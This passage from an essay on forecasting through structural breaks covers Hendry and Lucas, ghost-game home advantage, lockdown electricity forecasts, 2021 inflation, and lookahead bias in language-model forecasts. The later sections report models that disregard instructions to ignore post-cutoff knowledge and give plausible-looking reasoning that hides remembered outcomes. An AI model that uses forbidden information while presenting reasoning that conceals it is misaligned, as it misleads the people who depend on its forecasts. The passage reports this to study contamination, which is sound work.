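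Tests for changes in dynamics can be weaker still. Hendry simulated two variables that affected each other over 120 periods, and halfway through he reversed the sign of three of the four coefficients linking each period to the one before. The long-run averages stayed at zero. His tests detected this large change less than 25 percent of the time, even though he set them up as if the date of the break were known. A model fitted to the whole sample mixed the two halves and sometimes gave the wrong sign for the effect of a shock.

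Hendry and Santos changed every coefficient and constant in a similar system without moving its long-run averages, and their test detected the change less than 15 percent of the time. When they instead shifted only the constants, by five standard deviations of the noise for one period, the test detected the change almost every time. A relationship that looks stable may therefore have changed without moving the long-run averages.

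Multiplying each step indicator by *x* allows a search for changes in the slope itself. In an artificial example with 200 observations, Castle and colleagues found a temporary change in a policy variable's effect this way, though the change was barely visible in the data. But the search involves many more candidate variables, so it needs a stricter significance threshold.

British money demand in the 1980s shows why stable relationships are worth looking for. The Banking Act of 1984 allowed banks to pay interest on checking accounts, and Hendry and Mizon report that holdings of M1, a narrow measure of money, rose by more than 40 percent over a couple of years. Equations that measured the cost of holding money by the interest rate available elsewhere failed badly. The same equations remained stable when economists subtracted the interest rate on checking accounts from that rate. A rule that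 repeated the latest growth in money also avoided the failure, but it could not predict the effect of another change in interest rates. An economist who found the right measure only after the failure should get less credit than one who specified it beforehand.

### Stability is not yet proof of causation

The computer scientist Judea Pearl thinks that the 1983 definition obscures the causal question. In a draft paper, Pearl (2010), in *Exogeneity Revisited*, objects that it relies on probability distributions and their parameters, which do not by themselves contain causal information. He shows that with two yes-or-no variables, the parameters of the two models overlap completely under one way of writing the probabilities and not at all under another. Whether a variable is exogenous should not depend on notation. He proposes a simpler condition:

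P(*y* | do(*x*)) = P(*y* | *x*)

The left side is the probability of *y* when somebody sets *x* by intervention, and the right side is the probability of *y* when we only observe that value of *x*. Ordinary football attendances fail this condition when strong visiting teams draw larger crowds.

Pearl's condition helps explain why a stability test can miss the difference between a cause and something that always varies with it. Suppose hot dog sales at a ground are always proportional to the number of spectators. When the grounds closed to spectators, both fell to zero, so a model linking home advantage to hot dog sales would remain exactly as stable as one linking it to crowd size. We would need a different change to tell the models apart, such as closing the food stalls while supporters still attended. *Invariant causal prediction*, which looks for relationships that hold across several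 environments, needs suitably varied changes for the same reason.

### Crowd size and crowd effect

In the football equation, *a* + *k* × crowd, *k* is the effect of the crowd and *a* is the effect of everything else about playing at home. The closures changed the size of the crowd but not necessarily *k* or *a*, so a forecaster with the right *k* should have kept it and set the crowd to zero.

The leagues announced the date of the break, so researchers do not need to search for it, but the second stage of the test may be unable to separate the effect of the crowd from that of the break. If every match before the restart had a full crowd and every match after it had none, the crowd variable and the step indicator both fall from 1 to 0 at the restart. They are then the same variable, and no regression can divide the fall in home advantage between them. Researchers need matches in which the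 two variables differ, such as those played behind closed doors before the pandemic.

But there are so few of those matches that the difference between the crowd effect estimated from them and Hegarty and Whelan's estimate has a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.31 goals. That is larger than the entire home advantage, so a test on goals could not show whether removing the crowd had the same effect in 2020 as before.

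Yellow cards provide a better test. Before the restart, Reade, Schreyer and Singleton expected a change of about 0.5 cards per match in the visitors' favor, and Wunderlich and colleagues later found a change of 0.48. The margin of error on this comparison is roughly 0.3 cards, and the two studies did not cover the same leagues. Still, the results suggest that the effect of crowds on referees neither disappeared nor doubled during the pandemic.

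The effect of crowds could also have changed when supporters returned. Schank and colleagues suggest that Bundesliga teams had become unused to supporters. If so, there was a break in *k*, and a forecaster that modelled matches in empty grounds perfectly could still have failed during the reopening.

The same approach can check the relationships inside a forecaster. For example, the market's estimate of the crowd effect, *k*, stayed steady through the erratic early results. A forecaster's *k* should stay the same and also fully account for any step in the results when the crowd changes. Stability alone is not enough, because the ground-only forecaster's *k* is always zero.

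### Hendry and Lucas

Hendry argues that forecast failures mainly come from location shifts, which may have nothing to do with people reacting to a new policy. Many economists took the failures of the 1970s as evidence for the Lucas critique of models that ignore changing expectations. Hendry also doubts that people form expectations as the critique requires. If the economy shifts without warning, nobody can know how every piece of information will affect the outcome. Sensible people may instead use a simple rule that adapts quickly, such as expecting this year's inflation to equal last year's. A new policy would then change their forecasts but not their rule.

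In Lucas's example, each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by half a percent. If people expect inflation to match last year's, and the government raises it permanently from 2 to 4 percent, output is 1 percent above trend for one year and then returns to normal. An equation that relates output to the change in inflation still holds under the new policy, as Hendry would expect, but the old relationship between output and the level of inflation breaks down, as Lucas warned.

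The simple rule also has limits. If the government raised inflation by two points every year, people following the rule would underestimate it by two points every year, and output would stay 1 percent above trend indefinitely. People would presumably notice the error, and Hendry accepts that such a "gear change" could lead them to adopt a different rule.

Hendry also objects that Lucas treats every change in policy alike. When a central bank raises interest rates as it usually does in response to high inflation, it changes the value of a policy variable but still follows the same policy. If the model already includes interest rates, its relationships need not change.

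Finally, Hendry points out that researchers have found little evidence of the critique in practice. This argument is weaker, because his own simulations show that tests often miss changes in how people react. Hendry and Santos also cite Psaradakis and Sola's claim that earlier tests of super exogeneity had relatively little power to detect the problem Lucas described. Hendry concedes that undetected changes could be dangerous for policy, because a model that blends two periods may recommend the wrong action. He expects most policy changes to expose such mistakes quickly by shifting averages, but admits that this is "cold comfort to the policy maker".

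Hendry seems right that a failed forecast alone is weak evidence for the Lucas critique. But the relationships that matter most for policy are among the hardest to check, which supports Lucas's caution about using them.

Hendry's later work with Castle and Martinez further supports Lucas by showing that a policy change can itself cause a forecast failure. Suppose a central bank expects each one-point rise in its interest rate to lower inflation by 1 point, but the true effect has become 0.75. Raising the rate by 2 points will then leave inflation half a point higher than forecast, even if nothing else has changed. Castle and colleagues therefore argue that policymakers should test for invariance before they act. In their artificial economy, an earlier policy change had shifted the averages, and the step-indicator test strongly rejected the model's invariance before the later, larger failure.

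## Separating foresight from re-learning in models hit by real shocks

The naive rule in Hendry's examples recovers one period after a location shift, because its next forecast repeats the new level. A forecaster can therefore build a good record after a break without anticipating anything. To tell whether the record reflects any foresight, we need to know which data the forecaster had when making each forecast.

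Researchers use two main protocols. With a *fixed forecast origin*, the forecaster receives data up to a date before the break and must predict the whole period that follows. With *rolling updates*, the forecaster makes a prediction, receives the outcome, and makes the next prediction.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. A city uses 100 units of electricity a day until a lockdown cuts this to 80. One forecaster is a program that has no information about lockdowns and moves its forecast halfway toward the latest outcome each day. The other is an engineer who knows how much power offices and factories use. Before the lockdown, she predicts that demand will fall to 83, and she never revises her forecast. The table shows their errors.

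| Day of lockdown | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker, rolling updates | 20 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 6.6 |
| Tracker, fixed origin | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Engineer, either protocol | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If scoring starts on the third day, the tracker's average error under rolling updates is 2.3, which is lower than the engineer's, but the tracker fails completely under a fixed origin. Its first-day forecast is the same under both protocols, so a study with rolling updates can still reveal something about foresight if it reports the earliest errors separately, instead of only as part of a monthly average.

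Freezing a model's coefficients is not enough to create a fixed origin. If yesterday's demand is an input, the effects of the break enter the forecast a day later, even without refitting. A fixed-origin test has to withhold every input that contains outcomes from after the break, but it should still supply information about the break itself.

### French electricity demand in the first lockdown

Électricité de France, France's main electricity supplier, relies mostly on *generalized additive models* to forecast demand. These models add up the separate effects of the time of year, day of the week, temperature and recent demand. *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France* (Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude, 2020) fits such a model to data from 2012 to August 2019, then tries several ways of adapting it. The table gives the average error as a percentage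 of demand.

| Method | September 2019 to 15 March 2020 | 16 March to 15 April | 16 April to 7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Kalman filter, gradual change | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter, sudden change allowed at lockdown | 1.26% | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Correction borrowed from Italy | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
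| Weighted combination of all methods | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The original model's error more than tripled in the first month. It then fell, although the coefficients stayed the same. The inputs included demand on the previous day and in the previous week, which probably explains part of the recovery.

A *Kalman filter* updates a model's coefficients after each outcome. It belongs to a family of *state-space models*, which treat the coefficients as hidden quantities that drift over time. With a single coefficient that represents the level of demand, the update is

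new estimate = old estimate + weight × forecast error

weight = *P* ÷ (*P* + σ²)

Here *P* is the variance that measures uncertainty in the current estimate, and σ² is the variance of the ordinary noise in demand. If the estimate is 100, *P* is 1 and σ² is 9, the weight is 0.1, so an outcome of 80 lowers the estimate only to 98. Each outcome also reduces *P*, and the modeler adds a small amount back every day to allow for drift. If the modeler instead adds 80 to *P* on the day of the lockdown, the weight becomes 81 ÷ 90, or 0.9, and the same outcome lowers the estimate to 82.

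Obst and colleagues used a filter to adjust ten coefficients at once. The coefficients rescaled each effect, such as the curve relating temperature to demand, without changing its shape. Allowing for a sudden change at the lockdown date cut the first month's error from 3.66 to 2.73 percent. But this specified only that something had changed. The filter would have adapted just as readily if the lockdown had raised demand by the same amount, so the improvement is re-learning.

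Another method, *fine-tuning*, starts from the old coefficients and adjusts them in small steps to fit the new data. It performed about as well as the best filter, and only the coefficients on recent demand changed noticeably. The old model had learned, for example, that demand rises sharply from Sunday to Monday. During the lockdown every day resembled a Saturday, so the coefficient for Mondays fell and the one for Saturdays rose. These changes describe the new weekly pattern accurately, but they don't represent the closing of offices.

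The correction borrowed from Italy comes closer to foresight, because it used no French lockdown data. Italy locked down about a week before France. Obst and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the Italian data, scaled the resulting changes in its coefficients to the size of French demand, and added them to the French model. Over 16 and 17 March, the corrected model's typical error was 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the original model and 2,674 for the best Kalman filter. The Italian correction later became worse than no correction, because Italian demand recovered faster than French demand.

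The early success deserves less weight because it covers only two days and because the researchers published the method in September 2020, when they already knew that France had followed Italy. The correction also drew on outcomes observed after a break, though in another country. Bookmakers may have used the same kind of evidence when they priced basketball games without crowds after seeing football played without them. A forecaster that applies a lesson from one case to another has done more than refit, but it may not understand why the two cases are alike.

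Treating every day as a Saturday is a rough theory of the lockdown, since offices close on Saturdays too. It correctly predicted that demand would fall but overestimated the fall, and its average error over the first month was larger than the unchanged model's. Adding it to the combination still cut the combined error from 3.01 to 2.54 percent, because the other methods were predicting too much demand.

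### A competition with daily feedback

In early 2021, a competition asked forecasters to predict a city's hourly demand 16 to 40 hours ahead, using data through 8 a.m. on the day before. *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues, 2022) reports that 37 teams entered the 30-day evaluation and only nine clearly beat a benchmark that repeated demand from the latest complete day of the same type. All the leading teams whose methods the organizers summarize used recent data to retrain or update their models.

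The competition's evaluation period ran from 18 January to 16 February 2021, and the teams could train on all the data since the first lockdown. The competition therefore tested how well they handled unstable demand, not whether anyone could have foreseen the fall in demand in March 2020.

*State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*, by the winners, de Vilmarest and Goude (2021), compares four kinds of model with and without a Kalman filter. The errors below are in megawatts, for a city that used about 1,100 megawatts on average.

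| Model | January and February 2020, no filter | Competition period, no filter | Competition period, with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past demand only (autoregression) | 27.0 | 14.6 | 14.3 |
| Linear regression | 19.9 | 22.8 | 11.2 |
| Additive model | 19.3 | 22.7 | 12.4 |
| Neural network | 20.6 | 16.7 | 12.4 |

The autoregression does not use temperature, which is a cause of demand in a city with electric heating. It was the worst of the four models before the pandemic but the best of the unfiltered ones a year later. Anyone who ranked the models by accuracy after the break would have concluded that the one with the least causal content best described what drives the city's demand. Once the filter kept the other three up to date, their information about weather and the calendar became useful again, and all three overtook the autoregression. Hendry and Mizon recommend combining such information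 with updating.

More adaptation can make forecasts worse. The additive model's error rose to 28.4, higher than with no filter, when the filter was set to allow one large change in March 2020 and none afterward. De Vilmarest and Goude also kept changing their procedure during the competition in response to the latest results. They calculated that their final error would have been 10.51 instead of 10.84 if they had kept the original procedure.

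### What mobility data added

The number of people going to work could explain why electricity demand fell in March 2020, while temperature and the calendar could not. Google and Apple published daily measures of movement based on phone data. In *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, Chen, Yang and Zhang (2020) tested these measures in 12 American and European regions. They built four versions of a neural network and compared the versions' errors over the first half of May 2020.

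| Version | Training data | Average error, 12 regions | Error in France |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2018 and 2019 | 11.4% | 22.7% |
| Retrained | 15 February to 30 April 2020 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| With mobility | Same dates, plus mobility | 5.4% | 5.9% |
| With mobility, regions trained together | Same dates, groups of similar regions | 3.1% | 4.1% |

Retraining alone barely improved accuracy on average. It helped greatly in France but more than doubled the error in Boston, where ten weeks of data were evidently too few. Adding mobility data to the same ten weeks reduced the error in all 12 regions, which is good evidence that mobility data contains information about demand that recent demand data does not.

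The improvement is large partly because the baseline was weak. The original network's error on French demand was 22.7 percent, which Chen and colleagues reduced to 4.1 percent with mobility data. The unchanged additive model of Obst and colleagues had an error of only 3.1 percent between mid-April and early June. The dates and weather inputs differ, so the comparison is rough, but a good ordinary model seems to have predicted demand better than Chen and colleagues' baseline suggests.

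Later work also found smaller gains. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) describes a simple correction based on mobility data. After being calibrated on a few errors from the pandemic, it reduced errors by two to four percentage points. *Pandemic Aware Day Ahead Demand Forecasting* (Arjomandi Nezhad, 2022) studied German demand and used data on government restrictions instead of mobility data. The restriction data improved the forecasts significantly, although most of the models still worked well without it.

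All the mobility models learned the link between movement and demand from pandemic data, so their success in May 2020 is re-learning. A test of foresight would need a link estimated from earlier variation in movement, such as that caused by holidays and strikes. But a model that includes mobility can at least be used to project how demand would change if mobility changed. Chen and colleagues projected Seattle's demand for January 2021 twice, once with mobility back at 90 percent of normal and once with it still at its spring 2020 level. The peak was more than 300 megawatts lower in the second projection, whereas an autoregression would give the same forecast in both cases.

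Mobility data have also proved useful outside lockdowns. *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* (2023) reports that, during the French energy-saving campaign of 2022, forecasts using mobile network data were significantly better than those of the best existing models. But movement is only a proxy for electricity use. If households turn down their heating without changing where they go, demand falls and mobility stays the same.

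### American inflation in 2021

In *Who Saw It Coming?*, Stevanović (2026) uses a true fixed origin, in which models receive data through December 2020 and forecast all 12 months of 2021. American consumer prices rose at an average annualized rate of 6.93 percent that year. His standard model, which predicts each month's inflation from the previous month's inflation and forecast error, forecasts 3.52 percent when fitted to data from 1960 to 2020.

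He also cites 3.89 percent from the Survey of Professional Forecasters. This is the average of four surveys taken during 2021, from 2.48 percent in February to a high of 5.09 percent in August, so the forecasters could update their predictions during the year and still fell well short. Stevanović warns that the surveys in his comparison do not all measure the same thing. The Blue Chip consensus, another survey, was 4.6 percent in December, with almost no disagreement among forecasters who had already seen most of the year's figures. They were almost certainly not forecasting the measure that reached 6.93 percent.

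Stevanović then applies an intercept correction to the standard model, but uses errors from an earlier period instead of the latest months. He calculates the errors the model would have made between February 1978 and January 1979, when inflation was also rising, and adds them month by month to the forecasts for 2021. On average, its forecasts would have been 3.31 percentage points too low then, so the correction raises the forecast for 2021 from 3.52 to 6.83 percent.

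The corrected forecast was nearly perfect on average, but its monthly errors were large. It predicted 4.65 percent for October, when the outcome was 11.51, and 8.28 percent for August, when the outcome was 3.41. Over the 12 months, the average miss was 2.8 points, compared with 3.5 for the uncorrected model. Stevanović argues that policymakers in early 2021 mainly needed to know whether inflation would be high for the year as a whole. This is reasonable, but it leaves only one correct number as evidence, and that number was correct partly because the monthly errors offset each other.

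His other adjustments also raised the forecast. Refitting the model to 1973–1980 alone gave 6.19 percent, with an average monthly miss of 2.1 points. Putting more weight on months when oil prices were growing about as fast as in December 2020 gave 7.82 percent.

| Method, using data through December 2020 | Average forecast for 2021 |
|---|---|
| Standard model, 1960–2020 | 3.52% |
| Model that switches between low- and high-inflation regimes | 3.29% |
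| Five machine-learning methods with 128 economic series, average | 3.00% |
| Kalman filter with a break in January 2020 | 1.73% |
| Standard model, errors borrowed from 1978–79 | 6.83% |
| Standard model, fitted to 1973–1980 | 6.19% |
| Standard model, weighted by oil-price growth | 7.82% |
| Outcome | 6.93% |

The Kalman filter did worst because it had quickly adapted to the unusually low inflation of 2020, which moved its forecast in the wrong direction just before the break. Quick adaptation had helped the electricity forecasters. When Stevanović let the filter update every month during 2021, its average one-month-ahead forecast rose to 4.88 percent.

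### Sample composition or the wrong model

Stevanović concludes from these results that the failure came from the composition of the sample and not from the form of the model. The years 1973 to 1980 make up only 96 of the 732 months from 1960 to 2020, or 13 percent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that inflation averages 3 percent in calm periods and 8 percent during supply disruptions. A model that pools all the months will settle near

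0.87 × 3 + 0.13 × 8 ≈ 3.7 percent,

which is far too low if a disruption is on its way. More elaborate models fitted to the same months fail for the same reason, while a simple model fitted to the right months does well. In support, Stevanović shows that borrowing errors from the late 1970s also works with three other simple models, whose forecasts rise from between 3.4 and 3.7 percent to between 6.1 and 7.9.

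Sample and form are harder to separate than this suggests. Football had even fewer relevant cases, with 160 closed-door matches among the 33,796 that Reade and colleagues collected. A program with no input for the crowd would average them with the other matches, and they would change the result very little. A program with such an input could estimate the crowd's effect by comparing the 160 matches with the rest. The estimate would be imprecise, but the many ordinary matches wouldn't push it toward zero. Rare cases are lost in the average only when the model has no variable to distinguish them, which is a fault in its form.

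The machine-learning methods had 128 series and still averaged 3.00 percent, so supplying more variables was not enough. Stevanović's successful forecasts relied on an economist to choose the years, based on the causal judgment that the supply disruptions of 2020 made the 1970s relevant.

### Whether the 1970s comparison needed hindsight

Stevanović's own account of May 2021 is the best evidence that his forecasts did not anticipate the break. He had lived through the Yugoslav hyperinflation, and he writes that he used the 1970s as a guide that month and produced forecasts far above any others available. But annualized inflation had already passed 6 percent in March, so he made these forecasts after the break's first effects had appeared, though before most people revised theirs.

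The comparison was possible in December 2020 only if the warning signs were visible then. Stevanović points to recovering oil prices, loose monetary and fiscal policy, and an extreme reading of the New York Fed's index of supply-chain pressure. Forecasters could see the first two. The index wasn't launched until January 2022, so forecasters would have had to judge the supply problems from shipping costs and other separate indicators.

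The 6.83 percent figure depends on which past errors he borrows. Starting points from September 1977 to April 1979 give forecasts of 6 to 8 percent for 2021. Those from 1974 and 1975 give negative inflation, because a recession was then bringing prices under control. The average over all 96 starting points from 1973 to 1980 is 5.00 percent. Refitting the model is less sensitive to the choice of period, since 34 of the 56 windows he tried give between 5.5 and 8.5 percent. A forecaster who had chosen the 1970s in good faith would probably have predicted high inflation, but the forecast could have been almost anywhere between 5 and 8 percent.

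Weighting by oil prices removes some of this discretion, because a formula selects the months. It worked for the main consumer price index but not for the version that excludes food and energy, where it forecast 2.21 percent, close to the standard model's 2.18 percent, and the outcome was 5.34 percent.

Stevanović also applied his methods to 1979, using the first oil shock as the precedent. The standard model predicted inflation of 8.00 percent, and the borrowed errors raised this to 12.92, close to the outcome of 12.45. Weighting by oil prices lowered it to 7.71. The success of the borrowed errors is encouraging, but inflation was high in both 1979 and 2021, so a forecaster who always expected the 1970s to return would pass both tests. To rule that out, we would need to apply the same method to years such as 2010 and 2011, when oil prices rose quickly and monetary policy was loose, and count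 the false alarms.

A similar question arises with household surveys, whose forecasts nobody could have adjusted afterward. In February 2021, Americans over 60 expected inflation of 4.0 percent over the next year, while those under 40 expected 3.0 percent. Stevanović attributes the difference to memories of the 1970s. Before the pandemic, older people already expected inflation about half a point higher than younger people did, so part of their success came from a standing tendency to give high answers. The other half point appeared before the large price rises and is better evidence of foresight, although the age groups also differ in ways other than their memories.

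### Pretrained models and New Zealand's GDP

*Time-series foundation models* are large neural networks that developers train on many unrelated series, such as electricity use, web traffic and retail sales. Users give them the history of a new series and ask for a forecast. Chen and Wang (2026), in *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, explain that these models do not re-estimate their parameters for the new series, which is why developers call the forecasts *zero-shot*. But the network weights past observations differently depending on the history it receives, so it can adapt to a break without refitting as soon as the user adds the latest outcome to that history.

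Jetwiriyanon, Susnjak and Ranathunga (2025), in *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting Using Time Series Foundation Models*, tested three families of time series foundation models on New Zealand's annual GDP growth from 1999 to 2024. They used a rolling test, forecasting one quarter ahead and adding each outcome to the history before the next forecast. They conclude that the models lose accuracy in sudden shocks but recover faster than classical methods.

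Results varied widely between models. From 2020 to 2022, a rule that repeated the latest growth rate had an average error of 6.4 percentage points, compared with 5.6 for Nixtla's TimeGPT and 2.5 for the largest version of Salesforce's Moirai. That version's error was about 17 times its 2017 to 2019 level of 0.15 points. In 2023 and 2024, TimeGPT's error was nearly three times that of the repeating rule, which is hard to reconcile with a quick recovery. The mid-sized version of Moirai still beat the rule, with an error of about 0.5 points against 0.85.

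The sample is also only twelve quarters, and the largest Moirai model's advantage over the repeating rule during the pandemic was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Part of that advantage may come from how annual growth is calculated, which is by comparing each quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. A collapse in one year therefore produces a rebound in the next year's figures, even if the economy has only returned to normal. Moirai's training data may also have included some of the outcomes, as with the language models that Stevanović tested.

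A fixed origin would not make this a useful test of mechanism. These models received only past GDP growth, so they had no information about the government's upcoming closure of shops and borders. They would almost certainly miss the collapse, but that would not show whether they could predict the effect of a lockdown from advance information about it.

### Home advantage in football rating programs

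When football stadiums were empty, the operator of a rating program could have lowered its estimate of home advantage by hand, the program could have re-estimated it from the results, or the estimate could have stayed the same. The main studies of these ghost games do not show which happened. Benz and Lopez estimated the new home advantage from the ghost games. Hegarty and Whelan used FiveThirtyEight's team ratings but did not test its forecasts of home advantage.

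We can still calculate what re-estimation would have looked like. Suppose a program makes a small correction after every match:

new home advantage = old home advantage + *g* × (actual home margin − expected home margin)

A larger *g* means faster learning but more sensitivity to luck. With a typical random error of 1.64 goals per match, the trade-off is as follows.

| *g* | Matches needed to make half the correction | Typical random error in the estimate |
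|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | 0.12 goals |
| 0.002 | 346 | 0.05 goals |

If the true fall was 0.13 goals, the faster program's random error is about as large as the fall itself. The slower program is more precise but would need more than a full Bundesliga season to adjust halfway.

Over the first 80 ghost games in Hegarty and Whelan's data, home teams did about half a goal worse than usual. The faster program would have responded by cutting its estimate of home advantage by about 0.28 goals. That is more than the entire advantage, so the program would briefly have favored the visitors, but betting handicaps showed no such swing.

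An adjustment by hand would instead appear as a single step on the day of the restart, with little movement after it. If the step was the right size, the operator would deserve the credit for foresight, because the program would only have applied the number the operator gave it. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need dated copies of the program's settings or forecasts from before the first ghost game, since its accuracy over the whole season could be much the same in either case.

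## Keeping remembered outcomes out of the test

A rating program fitted to results up to May 2020 has no information about June 2020, and dated copies of its forecasts can confirm this. A *large language model* might have that information, because it learns to predict the next word from an enormous collection of text. If that text extends past 2020, it probably includes reports of the ghost games and studies of how far home advantage fell. A model that "forecasts" worse results for home teams in empty grounds may then only be repeating what happened, which is called recall or *lookahead bias*.

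Recall can make a strict test almost uninformative. In the earlier example, a pass raised an observer's belief in the crowd mechanism from 30 to 77 percent. If memory lets a model without the mechanism pass 75 percent of the time, a pass raises that belief only to 31 percent.

### Measuring what a model remembers

The simplest check for remembered outcomes is to ask a model for an outcome without giving it anything to reason from. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for American economic figures, giving it only the name and date of each. The model's training data ended in October 2023. Its answers for the monthly unemployment rate were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points for months before that cutoff and 0.26 points for months after it. For GDP growth, the average error rose from 0.15 to 0.95 points.

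A model may remember an outcome without using the memory in its forecasts. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, therefore tested memory and its use separately. They had Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, rate news headlines as good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. In a separate query, they gave the model only the company's name, its ticker symbol and a date, and asked whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model could also answer "unknown". From the probabilities it assigned to the answers, they calculated

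Lookahead Propensity = P(up) + P(down)

A value near 1 means the model predicts a direction, and a value near 0 means it abstains. In July 2020, Kodak announced a government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose as much as 318 percent the next day. Given only the company and the date, the model put the probability of a rise at about 0.9999.

For the stock-news sample, average Lookahead Propensity peaked at about 0.88 in 2020. It stayed below 0.0001 in all 7,806 queries about 2024, after the model's training data ended. This drop is strong evidence that the measure detects training data. The level depends on the subject, however. For companies' investment spending, the average peaked at only about 0.05, also in 2020. That year, when the first ghost games were played, may therefore be one of the worst for testing language models.

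To find out whether memory affected the headline ratings, Gao and colleagues estimated, in simplified form,

next-day return = *b*₁ × rating + *b*₂ × propensity + *b*₃ × (rating × propensity)

A positive *b*₃ means that the ratings predict returns better when the model remembers more. Across 91,357 headlines from 2012 to 2023, a good rating was associated with a higher next-day return than a neutral one, by 0.14 percentage points when the propensity was 0 and 0.30 points when it was 1. In 2024, *b*₃ was no longer significant, although the ratings still predicted returns.

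The 2024 result is weaker evidence than it looks, because the propensity hardly varied that year and the regression could not have detected a *b*₃ of realistic size. The earlier result has another possible explanation. A model may remember dramatic days best, and headlines might move prices more on those days whether or not the model remembers them. Gao and colleagues present the test only as a way to detect contamination and do not estimate its size.

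*AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) uses two other checks that would suit football. One compares GPT-4o with GPT-3.5 over months that only GPT-4o's training covered. The other builds a currency portfolio entirely from a model's remembered returns and uses it as a benchmark. Researchers could similarly ask a model for the score of every ghost game, then check whether its forecasts contain any information beyond the remembered scores.

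### Changing only the date

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave language models the latest American interest rate, growth and inflation, and asked for forecasts one year ahead. They told the models to ignore anything else they knew from after a cutoff date three years earlier. Each question had two versions with the same figures, one giving the true date, such as 15 November 2008, and the other a date in February 2030. A model that followed the instruction should have made similar forecasts in both cases.

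The researchers ran each version of the question 100 times for each of 80 dates between 2005 and 2025. All three models, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, failed the test for all three economic variables. The gaps between versions were especially large around the 2007–2009 financial crisis and the pandemic. With the figures for November 2008, every model gave lower forecasts when the question included the real date. DeepSeek's explanations often looked like ordinary economic reasoning, so reading only those for 2008 would not have revealed the problem. With the real date, they cited the low interest rate as a sign of recession, but with the date changed to 2030, they gave more weight to the risk of inflation.

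A model could also fail because it responds to dates for reasons unrelated to memory. Eliseev and Seleznev checked for this by comparing forecasts across future dates up to 2035. The differences were mostly smaller, although some of Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month.

They also warn that a model can pass while using forbidden information in both versions, which is a serious limitation for football. Suppose researchers describe a match in an empty ground and date it to either June 2020 or June 2035. A model whose training text included the finding that home advantage roughly halved in empty grounds could apply it to both dates and give identical forecasts. The test would miss this because it can detect memories tied to a date but not a general lesson drawn from the outcomes.

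### Why common repairs fail

Researchers often tell a model to disregard everything after a certain date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to ignore information from after 2010 and asked whether quarterly GDP growth would exceed 2.5 percent. It was right for 97.6 percent of quarters before 2010 and 98.0 percent of quarters afterward. For quarters after its actual training cutoff, it was right 40 percent of the time. The 40 percent seems to represent two correct answers out of five, but the near-perfect score after 2010 is hard to explain unless the model remembered the outcomes.

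A lower score would not have shown that the instruction worked. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that a fully trained model's answers cannot establish how it would have answered if its training had stopped in 2010. A correct answer could come from skill or recall, and a wrong one could be a real forecast or an imitation of what forecasters believed at the time. Fine-tuning a model to forget has the same weakness. A model that has forgotten the information and one that has learned not to reveal it can give identical answers, so researchers could tell them apart only by examining the model's internals.

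Removing names and dates is also unreliable. GPT-4o identified the company, quarter and year of an earnings call by the furniture maker Ethan Allen even after researchers masked the call's names, numbers, places and dates. It also recognized the company in every masked call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. A masked ghost game might be just as recognizable if the question included the teams' recent results.

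Another common reassurance is that accuracy is similar on a small sample from after the cutoff. With 40 yes-or-no questions, an accuracy near 50 percent has a standard error of about 8 percentage points, so a fall from 60 to 50 percent could easily be chance. Lopez-Lira and colleagues therefore recommend making the post-cutoff data the main test if there are enough of them. If there are too few, similar accuracy before and after the cutoff does not rule out recall.

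Their proof shows that a model's answers alone can never establish whether it recalled the outcomes, but other evidence can make recall more or less likely. If a model answered "unknown" when asked about nearly every ghost game by date, it would be less plausible that it succeeded by recalling individual scores. Recall would still be possible, because a differently worded question might retrieve scores that the first one did not.

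### Leakage between related series

Developers of time-series foundation models, which learn from numbers instead of text, reuse the same public datasets for training and testing. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, traced 401 datasets across 22 models and found that only 6 percent had never been used to train any of them. Overlaps are hard to spot because the same data circulate under different names and at different scales.

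Even when a test series is kept out of the training data, a model can learn about an event from other series that the event affected. Meyer and colleagues trained two versions of a small neural network on 484 series, including seven stock indexes but not the American S&P 500. The stock data ended in December 2019 for one version and continued through 2020 for the other. Both versions forecast the S&P 500 during the pandemic crash. Up to the start of May, the version trained on the later data had an average error about 12 percent lower, and it did better in eight of ten runs. Afterward, the two were almost equally accurate. The experiment covers a single crash, but the leak came from less than 1 percent of the training observations.

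Jetwiriyanon and colleagues tested such models on New Zealand's GDP, which could have the same problem. Even if a model had never received New Zealand's figures, it could have learned the collapse and rebound of 2020 and 2021 from other countries' data. A model trained on the Bundesliga's ghost games would also have relevant information when tested on the Premier League. Bookmakers had that information too, so it is a leak only if the German matches took place after the date of the forecast.

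Meyer and colleagues propose testing only on observations more recent than the training data of every model in the comparison. For models trained on recent data, this rules out the ghost games of 2020 and 2021.

### Earlier cutoffs and advance forecasts

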